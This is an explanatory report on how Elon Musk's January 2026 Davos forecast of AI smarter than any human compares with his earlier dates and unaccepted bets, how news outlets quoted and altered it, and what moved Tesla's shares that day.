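# How Elon Musk's January 2026 Davos forecast of AI smarter than any human was received

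## What Musk forecast at Davos, and his earlier dates for the same milestone

On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that artificial intelligence (AI) might become smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would do so no later than 2027. News media reported this prediction (the Davos forecast), and Tesla's shares rose more than 4 percent the same day. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of rival companies had their own dates for this milestone. As of early December 2026, neither of Musk's deadlines has passed.

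The Forum is a Swiss organisation that brings heads of government, company executives and academics to the mountain resort of Davos every January. Musk spoke on the fourth day of the 2026 meeting with Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock and was interim co-chair of the Forum. *Live from Davos 2026*, by Forum staff (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), introduced Musk as the founder and chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, and owner of the social network X.

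They did not mention xAI, the company with the most direct stake in the forecast. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. Within three weeks of the talk he had merged xAI with SpaceX, and he reportedly planned to offer shares in the combined company to the public as early as June, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk also knows the industry from the inside because he co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He left it in 2018 and became one of its critics.

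### The wording

The conversation lasted about half an hour, most of it about robots, solar power and rockets. Musk gave dates for nearly everything, including Tesla's self-driving taxis and its humanoid robot, Optimus. He hoped to prove in 2026 that the Starship rocket could be fully reusable, and he expected orbit to be the cheapest place for AI data centres within two or three years. His AI forecast came 27 minutes in and took half a minute.

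Fink had asked what success with AI or space technology would look like in 10 or 20 years, and whether Musk was more certain about the next three, five or 10 years. Musk answered that he did not know what would happen in 10 years, then volunteered nearer dates. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that by the end of 2026 "we might have AI that is smarter than any human", and added, "I would say no later than next year." He also predicted that "probably by 2030 or 2031" AI would be smarter than "all of humanity collectively".

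The Forum's transcript contains errors. It has Fink calling Musk "Neelan", renders "abundance for all" as "a bund as a whole", and reverses the meaning of one of Musk's sentences by omitting "don't". Rev's *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026), a time-stamped transcript from a transcription company, is therefore a useful check on the forecast, and its wording there matches the Forum's apart from a false start. It also records Fink's whole response to the first two dates, which was "Wow". After the third date, Fink said that time was short, asked Musk what had inspired him, and did not return to the subject.

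Musk committed himself to a different degree with each date. He said only that AI smarter than any human "might" arrive by the end of 2026, so the forecast would be hard to call wrong even if it didn't. He was firmer about 2027, saying "no later than next year." He marked this as opinion with "I would say", but the claim still fails if the year ends without such an AI. For the third date, he said "probably" and allowed himself a year of slack. Anyone who quotes only the 2026 date is therefore quoting the forecast to which Musk committed least.

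The Forum's own pages immediately singled out different parts of the forecast. Markovitz and colleagues reported only the claim about all of humanity, dated it "By 2030", and left out both "probably" and 2031. On the transcript page, the editors highlighted the sentence about the end of 2026 as a quotation and left the other two dates in the running text.

Musk gave no definition of "smarter", no test and no probability. The only reason he offered was the rate at which AI was progressing.

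### What "smarter than any human" could mean

Among people who follow AI, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines are for either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans, though some people use the word only for AI beyond all humans combined.

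Neither term has an agreed boundary. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) quoted IBM's definition of AGI, under which AI must match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". Robin Pomeroy, who presents a podcast for the World Economic Forum, described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". AI that only equalled humans at every task would meet IBM's definition but not Pomeroy's, which requires AI to be smarter but allows a few exceptions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, rejected the term as "a sci-fi marketing ploy". Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years ...* quoted that remark alongside an earlier Musk forecast in April 2024.

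Musk has used both "digital superintelligence" and "AGI" for what looks like the same level of ability. In a July 2023 conversation with two members of the US Congress, reported by the International Business Times, he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human, at anything". He distinguished this from AI smarter than all humans combined, which he called a high bar. Nine months later, BusinessLIVE (2024) reported, he began an answer with "If you define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as smarter than the smartest human". At Davos he made the same comparison without using either term.

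The comparison can be read in at least three ways. On the strict reading, AI must be at least as good as the best human in every intellectual field. A system that proved theorems beyond any living mathematician but wrote weaker novels than the best living novelist would fail. On the broad reading, AI must be better overall than any one person across a wide set of intellectual tasks, but it may have some weak spots. A system that gave better answers than any single person could in law, medicine, programming and forty languages would pass even if it miscounted the chairs in a photograph. On the narrow reading, AI need only beat every human in one demanding field, as chess programs do.

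Chess programs reached that level long before 2026, so the narrow reading is a poor account of what Musk meant, since it has him forecasting something machines had already done. The reading could still work for a harder field, such as research mathematics, but Musk named no field.

Musk's own wording supports both the strict and the broad reading. His 2023 phrase "at anything" supports the strict one. His 2024 phrase "smarter than the smartest human" sets a lower standard than beating the best specialist in every field, because it compares AI with one person and no one person leads every field.

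A long interview on the podcast *Moonshots*, released about two weeks before Davos, makes the broad reading more likely. In the transcript that The Singju Post (2026) published, Musk expects AGI in 2026 but expects robots to need three years to outdo the best surgeons, so he evidently did not count manual skill as part of AGI. He also says that AI cannot yet do rocket engineering but probably will be able to within a year, then adds more modestly that it could by then be "meaningfully helpful". That would be an odd way to describe AI that surpasses the best engineers at SpaceX, which the strict reading requires by about the same time.

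### The earlier dates

Musk had repeatedly dated this milestone before Davos. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years (Cuthbertson, 2020, *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*). He added that this did not mean that "everything goes to hell in five years", only that things would get unstable or weird.

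He then became more cautious. At the end of May 2022, he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. In the July 2023 conversation, he put digital superintelligence five or six years away. At an event presenting xAI that month, he again thought AGI by 2029 was realistic, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out "what the hell is really going on"* (2023).

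In the spring of 2024, Musk moved his forecast about four years earlier. Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of AI forecasts, includes a post of 13 March 2024 in which he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". The archive names no author, so it is weak evidence on its own, but Musk said much the same on 8 April in a live interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who heads the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He guessed that AI smarter than any one human would come "probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, pointed out that Musk's previous date for full AGI had been 2029.

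Asked about AGI in the interview with Tangen, Musk also gave a looser date, "probably next year, within two years", which stretches to April 2026. With a month of that window left, Sherwood News' *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* (2026) noted that AI had not yet reached AGI. But Musk repeated the 2025 date. When Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on AI products at Google, asked him in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year", as Gizmodo recalled in December 2025.

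By then he had begun to speak of 2026. Sherwood News reported that in October 2025 he gave xAI's next model, Grok 5, a 10 percent chance of becoming the first AGI, the only numerical probability among these statements. In December he told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026, according to a leaked account of the meeting described in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*.

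The *Moonshots* interview comes from about the same time. It came out on 6 January 2026, but Musk refers to "next year in 2026" and his host, Peter Diamandis, cites a mid-December survey, so they must have recorded it in the last weeks of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported it on 13 January as a forecast for "this year".

The table counts months to the end of the target year wherever Musk named only a year.

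| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Target date | Months ahead | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Before July 2025 | Up to 60 | Missed |
| End of May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 91 | Open |
| July 2023 | Digital superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 60 to 72 | Open |
| 13 March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | 22 | Missed |
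| 8 April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | 21 | Missed |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | 19 | Missed |
| December 2025, to xAI staff | AGI | Possibly 2026 | 12 | Open |
| December 2025, on *Moonshots* | AGI | 2026 | 12 | Open |
| 22 January 2026, at Davos | AI smarter than any human | Possibly by the end of 2026, at the latest by the end of 2027 | 11 and 23 | Open |

Musk set no test for the milestone, so the verdict that he missed it comes from commentators. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, opened with a list of AI forecasts for 2025 that had not come true, including Musk's. Gizmodo had said the same of his forecast a few weeks earlier. Both judgments assume the strict or the broad reading. If AI was not yet smarter than any human at the end of 2025, it was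 not vastly smarter in July of that year, so Musk's 2020 forecast was also wrong.

Musk has not always put the milestone one year away. In 2022 and 2023 he said 2029, which has not yet been proved wrong. In the more than 21 months between his talks with Tangen and Fink, his nearest date moved only 12 months later, so by his own forecasts the milestone did come closer. Part of that is due to when he spoke, since "the end of next year" is further off in April than "the end of this year" is in January. His record is weaker on the 2025 date, which he let pass without comment. On *Moonshots* he said of AGI in 2026, "I've said that for a while actually". That fits his loose "within two years" of April 2024, but his best guess at the time was 2025.

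Musk's forecast at Davos was less certain, and its dates slightly later, than the one he had given a few weeks earlier on the *Moonshots* podcast. On the podcast he thought "we'll hit AGI" in 2026 and was "confident" that by 2030 AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. At Davos he said that AI smarter than any human "might" arrive in 2026, and would arrive by 2027 at the latest, and that AI would surpass all humans combined "probably by 2030 or 2031". In April 2024 he had predicted that AI would surpass all humans combined in 2029.

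His reasons have changed less than his dates. In 2024 he told Tangen that the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and that there were many software breakthroughs as well. On *Moonshots* he said that better algorithms alone could get about a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigabyte of an AI model's file size, on the same computer. Computers were also improving and budgets were growing, so he expected something like a tenfold improvement overall every year for the foreseeable future.

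This argument gives a rate of improvement, which is not enough to set a date. One would also have to know how far the best AI was from the best humans and how much of that gap a tenfold improvement covers, and Musk put a figure on neither. About 13 minutes before the forecast at Davos, he told Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI deployment, and that companies might be making more chips than they could turn on, perhaps later that year. This is compatible with his forecast, because a power shortage limits how many copies of an AI can run more directly than it limits how able the best one is, but Musk did not explain how the two statements fit together.

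Musk's forecasts about other technologies are a reason to give this one less weight. Morris observed that they are often premature, especially for products Musk is trying to sell: he had said for years that fully self-driving Teslas were imminent, his date for a flight to Mars had slipped from 2024 to 2029, and Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late. Musk himself tells a story of predictions that held up. He left a doctoral programme at Stanford after a few days, and he said on *Moonshots* that the professor who had let him go wrote decades later that all of Musk's predictions about lithium-ion batteries had come true.

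### The bets that Musk did not take

Twice before Davos, critics tried to get Musk to bet on his dates. They first tried after his message to Dorsey about 2029. On 31 May 2022 Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who had founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber, drafted a $100,000 bet against him. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts soon raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) then set out the terms in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

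They did what Musk had not done and wrote resolution criteria, the conditions, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. Marcus compiled five tests with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and AI would have to pass at least three:

1. Watch a film and say accurately who the characters are and what conflicts and motives drive them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
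3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with someone who is not an expert. Joining up existing libraries does not count.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, and convert them into a symbolic form that allows symbolic verification.

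Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website next to an older bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, agreed that the tests would mark real progress. Three days after the first offer, Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that there was "still no word" from Musk.

These terms were easier to meet than the Davos forecast would be. They required a competent cook rather than the best cook alive, and Musk could win the money even if the AI failed two of the five tests. An AI that failed two tests would fall short of the strict reading of the forecast, and perhaps of the broad one.

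Musk's silence about the bet doesn't show whether he believed his forecast, though it did mean that nobody held him to a test. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. But by their own account half a million dollars was a trivial sum to him, so he had little to gain by accepting, and a busy man can ignore a challenge for reasons unrelated to what he believes.

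The second attempt at a bet came the day after the interview with Tangen in April 2024. Marcus offered to bet 1 million dollars against the forecast for the end of 2025, and moments later an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to 10 million. Marcus's open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, closed with the question "Are you in?" There is no record that Musk accepted.

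The letter set a deadline, the end of 2025, and a level, "human-superior AGI", but had no list of tests like the one from 2022. Marcus left the longer-range half of Musk's forecast out of the wager. Musk had told Tangen that in five years the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans, and Marcus could not work out what that meant. The Davos version, AI smarter than all of humanity collectively, is not much easier to bet on, because it could mean that all AI systems together do more thinking than all people do, or that one system could outperform all of humanity working on the same problem. These could happen many years apart.

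If Musk had accepted the 10 million dollar bet in 2024, he would probably have lost, though without agreed tests he could have disputed the result. The stake was less than 0.002 percent of his fortune, which Entrepreneur put at 632 billion dollars in December 2025.

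## How news media reported the forecast in the first days

Many news reports on Musk's Davos session led with something other than his AI forecast, and some left the forecast out. Several of those that included it changed how certain he had sounded. Reporters had many other remarks to choose from, since Musk also gave dates for most of his projects, joked about Greenland and explained why humans might be alone in the universe.

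### Robots, aliens or AI

The news agency AFP's report, *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all* (2026), ran on the site Free Malaysia Today and, in a slightly shorter version with the same headline, on the South African broadcaster eNCA's site. Both versions opened with Musk's plan to sell Optimus robots to the public in 2027 and covered the AI forecast only near the end, though Free Malaysia Today also put it in the subheading.

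Other outlets also led with Musk's predictions about robots. The headline of Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) was about robot sales by the end of 2027. Brezar's *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance*, for Euronews, mentioned the AI forecast in one sentence halfway down, under a subheading about ageing. TMTPost, a Chinese technology site that also publishes in English, led with the robot majority in *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Outnumber Humans*.

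Some reports on the robot story left out the AI forecast. CBS News' *Elon Musk, a fierce Davos critic, tells World Economic Forum* omitted it but included a Barclays estimate that the market for humanoid robots, now worth 2 to 3 billion dollars, would reach at least 40 billion by 2035. The Irish Times' *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, and Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* (2026) also omitted the AI forecast.

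A few reporters emphasized subjects other than the AI forecast. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, focused on Musk's belief that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, and the Fortune article did not mention the forecast. Technology Magazine's *Davos* led with self-driving cars and covered solar power and tariffs before AI. The Forum's own writer, Akram (2026), put "abundant future" in the headline of *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*.

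Indian outlets led with the AI forecast. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) had a headline about AI smarter than any human "by next year". NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* called the forecast a "bombshell". A second NDTV report, *Davos 2026*, led on AI outsmarting all of humanity within five years, as did the Lokmat Times. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) used the same five-year period.

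Outlets elsewhere also led with AI. Umeh's (2026) *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*, in Nigeria's Vanguard, combined the forecast with Musk's economic promises. The Chinese news site Huanqiu ran Li Sa's (2026) *马斯克在达沃斯预测:AI将在5年内超越全人类集体智慧* ("Musk predicts at Davos: AI will surpass the collective intelligence of all humanity within 5 years"). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* used the nearest date instead.

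Headlines in other languages are easiest to compare in OECD's *Elon Musk Announces Plans to Commercialize Tesla's Humanoid Robots by 2027* (2026), an index kept by an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents. Le Figaro, France 24 and at least four Slovak outlets reported that Musk wanted to put Optimus on sale by the end of 2027. Because the index collects articles on the robot announcement, it can't show how often the French or Slovak press emphasised robots over AI. But some of the articles it lists did emphasise AI. Lejourguinee, in Guinea, began its headline with the arrival of superhuman AI at the end of 2026, and a week after the talk the Spanish-language Diario Occidente said AI "will surpass" the human intellect that year.

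The AI forecast probably appeared lower in news stories for two reasons. First, it was older news than the robot date, since Fortune had reported a firmer version from the *Moonshots* podcast nine days earlier. The Bloomberg copy in The Irish Times called the robot date "a more concrete timeline" and compared it with Musk's "very rough guess" in January 2025 that Tesla would start delivering Optimus to other companies in the second half of 2026. Second, several minutes of the talk were about robots. Fink asked directly how soon they could be working in factories, but asked no such question about the AI forecast.

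The sixteen reports in the table are a selection, not a systematic sample. Most are in English, and several are undated but evidently come from the days right after the talk. The last column concerns the end of 2026, the date Musk qualified with "might".

| Outlet | Leads on | Where the AI forecast appears | Did "might" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today, India | AI smarter than any human by next year | Headline and opening | Yes, as "may" |
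| NDTV, India, "Will Have AI" | AI smarter than any human by year end | Headline and opening | In the quotation, but the headline has "will" |
| NDTV, India, "Davos 2026" | AI outsmarting all of humanity | Headline and opening | No, replaced by "already" |
| Firstpost, India | AI passing humans within five years | Headline and opening | Yes, as "could" |
| Lokmat Times, India | AI passing all of humanity | Opening | Yes |
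| Umeh, Vanguard, Nigeria | An economic boom driven by AI | Headline and opening | Yes, as "may" |
| Li, Huanqiu, China | AI passing all of humanity | Headline and opening | In the quotation, but not in the summary |
| AFP, in Free Malaysia Today and eNCA | Robots for all | Near the end; also in the Malaysian subheading | No |
| Brezar, Euronews | Robots outnumbering people | Subheading and middle | No |
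| Technology Magazine, trade press | Self-driving cars | Middle | Yes |
| Quartz, US | Musk repeating himself | Second half | Yes |
| CleanTechnica, US | Whether to believe Musk's promises | Middle | No |
| CBS News, US | Robots outnumbering people | Absent | Not applicable |
| The Irish Times, Ireland | Optimus going on sale | Absent | Not applicable |
| Engadget, US | Doubts about Optimus | Absent | Not applicable |
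| Rogelberg, Fortune, US | Humans as the only intelligent life | Absent | Not applicable |

Twelve of the sixteen reports mentioned the forecast. Eight of those twelve kept a word marking the 2026 date as uncertain, which in four cases was "might". Six of the seven reports that led on AI kept such a hedge, compared with two of the five that mentioned the forecast further down. These numbers are too small to support a rule, but a plausible explanation is that reporters who lead on a forecast tend to quote it, while those who mention it in passing summarise it and can easily drop "might".

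### The quotations against the transcript

The World Economic Forum and Rev published separate transcripts that agree on the wording of the forecast, so they are a fair standard for checking quotations of it. The transcripts differ elsewhere on who will make enough robots to saturate human needs. In the Forum's version Musk says "we" will, and in Rev's he says the robots will. NDTV quoted the first version and Business Today something close to the second, so it would be unfair to call either a misquotation.

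AFP quoted Musk accurately but replaced his "might" with "will". Its quotation begins just after the hedge, at "smarter than any human", and AFP introduced it in its own words, writing that the AI boom "will have models that are" smarter than any human by the end of 2026.

In Euronews, Brezar paraphrased Musk as saying that AI "would become smarter than any individual human" by the end of 2026, with no hedge and no mention of 2027. In Huanqiu, Li, who named Euronews and Business Insider as sources, opened with a similar flat statement in Chinese but then quoted Musk at length with the hedge intact (可能, "may"). A careful reader could have noticed that Li's summary was stronger than the quotation.

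The same mismatch is easier to see at NDTV, where the headline has "Will Have" but the quotation in the body has "we might have". NDTV also wrongly ran two of Musk's sentences together in the body, so that he appears to give a contradictory date, "no later than next year, probably by 2030 or 2031". He had paused between the sentences while Fink said "Wow".

The other NDTV report changed the forecast into a claim about the present. It quoted Musk as saying that AI was already "smarter than any individual human" in 2026 and "may" surpass all of humanity within five years. The first quotation is not in the transcript. The report also dropped the "might" Musk had used for the near date and replaced his "probably" for the later one with "may". NDTV's two reports therefore conflicted, with one saying that such AI already existed and the other that it would exist by December.

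Business Today published its report on the evening of the talk and reworded nearly everything it put in quotation marks. It has Musk saying "Definitely by next year" where he said "I would say no later than next year". The change keeps the deadline but removes the only sign that he was giving an opinion. The Vanguard made the forecast more tentative. It quoted Musk as saying that AI smarter than any human "may" arrive "by the end of this year or next year at the latest", which applies the hedge to both dates, though Musk had hedged only the first. The same article also credits Musk with citing Tesla's compounded return of 43 percent since it went public, a figure that Fink gave.

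Three reports quoted or paraphrased Musk as saying that AI was advancing faster than others realised or expected, but the Forum's transcript contains no such remark. Business Today reported that he said the world was moving toward super-intelligent AI faster than "most people realise". Firstpost's version was that AI was evolving faster than "most experts anticipated", and the Vanguard's was that "most policymakers and institutions" had failed to see how fast it was moving. Business Today also reported that he attributed the speed to advances in computing power and software. He had given those reasons in 2024 and on *Moonshots*, but not in the Davos conversation.

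Firstpost presented the forecast as a warning, writing that Musk "warns" and had "sounded the alarm". Musk did tell Fink that people must be very careful with AI, referring to the *Terminator* films, but he said this twenty minutes before the forecast. He made the forecast in answer to a question about what success would look like.

Some of these errors probably came from copying. Both NDTV reports and Firstpost contain the sentence "If things go well, we expect to sell humanoid robots to the public", followed by the date, but Musk did not say it in that form. ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* reports him as promising that by 2030 or 2031 "the neural network will be smarter than all of humanity". ForkLog also publishes in Russian, and the odd phrase reads like a quotation translated from English into Russian and back. ForkLog's headline also introduced the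 term AGI, which Musk had avoided at Davos and whose definition is disputed.

CleanTechnica's *Elon's Promises At Davos* (2026), which appeared three days after the talk and drew on other outlets' reports, changed Musk's forecast in two ways. It dropped "might" from the quotation, leaving "I think we have AI that is smarter than any human this year", which sounds more certain and could almost be about the present. It also gave 2035 as his date for AI smarter than all of humanity, though he had said 2030 or 2031. The article is very hostile to Musk, but that does not explain the later date, which makes him look more cautious than he was and seems to be a mistake.

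Some outlets made smaller cuts to the same long-range date. The Lokmat Times kept "might" but replaced "probably by 2030 or 2031" with an ellipsis, which left an unqualified statement that AI will be smarter than humanity five years from now. Quartz cut the same phrase without an ellipsis and changed "no later than next year" to "the end of next year", which is presumably what Musk meant.

Some headlines also got Musk's robot forecast wrong. He gave the end of 2027 as the date for selling Optimus, but two Italian headlines in the OECD index, from L'Unione Sarda and Tom's Hardware, had the robots on sale by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware ran another article the same day with the right year. The Slovak outlets wrote more careful headlines than most English ones, reporting that Tesla "could" start selling robots by the end of 2027, while Axios wrote "will".

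Some of these changes don't affect what Musk can be held to. "May" and "could" are fair substitutes for "might", and "definitely" makes the 2027 claim more emphatic but doesn't change what would make it false. Dropping "might" is worse, particularly in a report that also drops 2027. Euronews did both, leaving a single firm prediction that will be false if no such AI exists by the end of 2026, whereas under Musk's own wording the deadline is the end of 2027.

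### Why it was not an acceleration

PPC Land, a news site that covers digital advertising, wrote that the timeline "represents an acceleration from previous industry forecasts", but it was one to two years later than Musk's own previous forecast. In the spring of 2024 he had given a date around the end of 2025, which passed three weeks before he spoke at Davos.

An accurate headline in January 2026 would have been that Musk had put back his date for superhuman AI by at least a year. A reporter might easily think the forecast had accelerated, because "by the end of this year" sounds nearer than "by the end of next year", even though the calendar date was now later.

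PPC Land compared Musk with the industry rather than with his own record, but its evidence doesn't support that claim either. It cited the 2026 predictions of Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who wrote about AI that augments human abilities and, in PPC Land's words, "stopped short of predicting superintelligence within half a decade". Vogels gave no date for superintelligence, so his predictions don't show that he expects it later than Musk does. The article also cited an estimate of 250,000 quantum computing jobs by 2030, which isn't clearly relevant to when AI will surpass people.

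ForkLog placed Musk among a growing group of technology company leaders who expected AGI within a few years rather than decades. The two sites gave readers opposite impressions of how unusual his forecast was, and neither mentioned that he had wrongly forecast the same milestone before.

### What context reporters added

Several reporters checked Musk's record, but nearly always on robots and cars. Engadget called him "the master of unrealistic timetables" and thought the Optimus date might be the "nuttiest one yet". It said there was no proof beyond Musk's word that the robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factory, that reports suggested human operators had steered them remotely in earlier demonstrations, and that the head of the programme had recently left. Engadget also noted that Musk had left himself room for delay, since sales would start only once Tesla was confident that the robots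 were safe and reliable. The article mentions AGI once, in a joke that groups the robot date with "two years to AGI".

Rogelberg also reported that Optimus kept falling behind its production schedule, and that two days before the talk Musk had said early production would be "agonizingly slow". Rogelberg was one of the few reporters to cite an outside scholar, Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics. In an essay published the year before, Charbonneau had argued that technology leaders treat the future as a race against catastrophe and use that to justify escalation regardless of the consequences. Her criticism applies to Musk's reasons for building technology and does not address whether his dates are realistic.

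Quartz did the most to show a pattern of missed predictions. Under a headline about "the same pitch, the same timelines, and the same caution tape", it recalled that in 2019 Musk promised more than a million robotaxis "next year for sure", and that in 2020 he was "very confident" Tesla's self-driving software would be complete by the end of that year. CleanTechnica added a more recent missed prediction, from July 2025, that the robotaxi service would cover half the US population by the end of that year. Quartz observed that Musk's claims about AI land like a fire alarm "even with repetition", but neither outlet gave an earlier date for those claims.

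Among the reports in the table, only Li's, in Huanqiu, mentioned an earlier date Musk had given for the same milestone. In a report of just a few sentences, Li recalled Musk saying in 2024 that new AI models might surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 or in 2026. Li drew no conclusion from this. The added "or in 2026" makes the old forecast seem still open, although Musk's best guess at the time was the end of 2025.

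AFP called the conversation "remarkably subdued" and said Fink had not pressed Musk on the sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, or on claims that false news persisted on X. NDTV and Technology Magazine also mentioned the Grok controversy. The word Grok does not appear in the World Economic Forum transcript, which is consistent with AFP's account. Fink was a host, not a reporter, and ended by calling Musk "a great friend" and agreeing with his optimism. His silence on Grok has some bearing on the forecast, because a host who avoids hard questions about an existing AI product is unlikely to ask what "smarter than any human" means.

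Readers also learned from those mentions of Grok that Musk had his own AI company. Business Today, Firstpost, the Vanguard and Euronews did not say this, and introduced him only as the head of Tesla, or of Tesla and SpaceX. The first three put his AI forecast in their headlines.

Reporters disagreed about Musk's closing remark that an optimist who turns out to be wrong has a better life than a pessimist who turns out to be right. AFP presented it as a caveat to everything he had predicted, while Quartz called it "mood management". In the transcript, Fink had asked for any last words and Musk had just encouraged everyone to be excited about the future, so he seems to have meant the remark as advice about attitude. It is still revealing after half an hour of predictions with dates attached, and AFP was right to report it. The French broadcaster BFM went further, with a headline in which Musk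 admits to being "a little optimistic" about deadlines. The Forum's transcript contains no such admission, though he may have made it elsewhere.

### Plain reporting and the speaker's record

Simply reporting what Musk said is defensible. He controls one of the companies trying to build such an AI, so his expectations are news whether or not they are sound, and some outlets were already reporting a rise in Tesla's shares. Readers who get his exact words and dates can check them later. Commentary can crowd out accuracy. CleanTechnica asked whether anyone should believe Musk's promises, but misquoted his AI forecast and gave the wrong year for the second half of it. Past failures are also limited evidence. Tesla's robotaxis depend on regulators and on one company's engineering, whereas any of several companies could build the AI that Musk described, so his AI forecast could be right even if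 he keeps being wrong about his cars.

That last argument supports including Musk's record on AI rather than omitting it. Without that record, a reader would take his forecast of such AI within the year for a new judgment based on the latest progress. The missed date of 2025 shows that he had been saying for almost two years that the same event was about a year away. The old date doesn't refute the new one, because a forecaster who keeps saying "next year" will eventually be right if the event ever happens. But it does show how much readers can rely on "by the end of this year" when Musk says it.

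Lack of room is a weak excuse for leaving out Musk's record on AI forecasts, since Li covered it in one sentence. Engadget, Quartz, Rogelberg and the Bloomberg reporters all mentioned Musk's history with robots or cars, so they evidently thought a record was relevant to a forecast. They may have left out his AI record because a late robot is easy to recognise, while nobody had agreed on what would count as AI smarter than any human. Gary Marcus, who had twice tried to get Musk to bet on his AI dates, took up the complaint about the press in September.

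## Why Tesla's shares rose more than 4 percent that day

Tesla's shares closed at 449.36 dollars on 22 January, up 4.15 percent, according to *Tesla Starts Driverless Robotaxi In Austin* (Shaikh, 2026), a report for the financial news service Benzinga. They had closed at about 431 dollars the day before. None of the market reports attributed the gain to Musk's AI forecast, and the shares had started rising before he spoke.

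Business Insider's *Live Davos updates* (2026) listed the talk for 4:30 p.m. in Davos, or 10:30 a.m. in New York. Musk may have started late, since Ukraine's president had begun his speech there about half an hour late that afternoon. During the afternoon in New York, Musk announced on X that Tesla's robotaxis were carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, without a safety monitor, the employee who sits in the front seat and can intervene. The exact minute of the post is uncertain, but Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) gave a 2:30 p.m. share price that already reflected it. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), an updated version of the story, is time-stamped 2:38 p.m.

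| New York time | Event | Tesla's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January, 4:00 p.m. | Market closes | About 431 dollars, up about 3 percent on the day |
| 22 January, 9:30 a.m. | Market opens | Above the previous close |
| 10:30 a.m. | Scheduled start of the Davos talk | Not known |
| 10:57 a.m., if the talk began on time | Musk gives his AI forecast | Not known |
| Afternoon, by 2:30 p.m. | Musk posts about robotaxis | Reaches its high for the day so far, up as much as 4 percent |
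| 4:00 p.m. | Market closes | 449.36 dollars, up 4.15 percent |

The online broker FXOpen reported in *Tesla (TSLA) Shares Jump After Musk's Davos Remarks* that the session "opened with a bullish gap", meaning that the first trades, at 9:30, were at higher prices than the day before. Musk's remarks at 10:30 cannot explain that earlier rise.

Reporters differed on how much of the gain came before Musk's post. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) reported that most of it came afterwards. Molla wrote in *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxis are operating without drivers, sending stock higher*, for Sherwood News, that the shares were "extending" earlier gains. Both accounts can be right if the shares were up by less than 2 percent when he posted.

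### Robotaxis, robots or tariffs

Most of the reports credited the rise to Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla had launched the Austin service seven months earlier with a monitor in every car, and Musk had repeatedly promised to remove the monitors by the end of 2025. Bloomberg News reported that Tesla's shares rose to their high for the session after his post, and that shares in the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft fell more than 3 percent that day before recovering somewhat. The fall in Uber and Lyft is the better evidence for the robotaxi explanation, because a cheaper driverless competitor gives investors a reason to sell those shares, while a trade deal or a humanoid robot gives them little. But Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its Miami service to paying riders the same day, which could also explain the fall. Asianet Newsable, in a report from the investor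 network Stocktwits, mentioned the Miami opening and still credited Tesla's gain to robotaxis.

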